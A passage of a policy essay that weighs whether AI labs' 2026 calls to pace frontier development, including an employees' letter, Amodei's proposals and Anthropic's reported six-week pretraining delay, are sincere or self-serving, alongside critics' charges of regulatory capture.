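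The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", is relevant mainly to the question of motive. Its 1,134 original signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. A day later, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, gave a higher count. The employees wanted a way to slow AI down to be available if needed, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Critics immediately repeated the old charges. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote: "It is their company. They could just stop." Others saw established firms trying to keep competitors out.

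So many signatures from inside the labs make "theater" harder to believe, since many signers would have to be pretending. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, add that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer think it is safe to release their companies' strongest models. The letter is weaker evidence against "self-serving" because, as with the extinction statement, the companies gave up nothing when they endorsed it.

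Amodei went further in September, when he called for the labs to slow the improvement of their models. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was making the risks worse, but observed that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A general slowdown can benefit the company in the lead. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) added that Amodei was very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the sale of the company's shares to the public.

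President Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, then told the labs to slow down without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted the companies to be disciplined through product liability, meaning lawsuits over harm, rather than a system of official approval. Critics could now judge a lab's sincerity fairly clearly by whether it would accept a burden that its rivals did not have to share.

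Anthropic has since delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, according to a 30 November announcement by Amodei that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In 2023 critics could say that the signatories had kept building without interruption, and this delay is at least a small exception. But the account is Amodei's own, and better security protects Anthropic's property as well as the public.

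*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed legislation. According to VandeHei and Allen, the proposals include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is used to help develop the next, and possibly government power to block training or releases. Sacks called this obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that big labs could absorb the fixed costs, while the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The objection is serious, but its strength depends on which models a law covers. Mandatory audits for every model could put a start-up that adapts a small model out of business, while rules confined to the largest training runs would hardly affect it.

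Other critics think Amodei has asked for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible while the United States negotiates an international slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. A self-interested chief executive would reject a pause, the most expensive remedy, but so would someone who honestly expected to build AI safely.

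Since the podcast, it has become more common to accept the danger and distrust the labs at the same time. Karpf does, and Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues that AI needs regulation but that the solution should not be left to Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither man's suspicion depends on the risk being overblown. Sacks's narrower charge of capture will be easier to judge once there is a law. As of early December 2026, VandeHei and Allen had found no new legislation since Amodei's first appeal, only a voluntary accord under which the labs police themselves.
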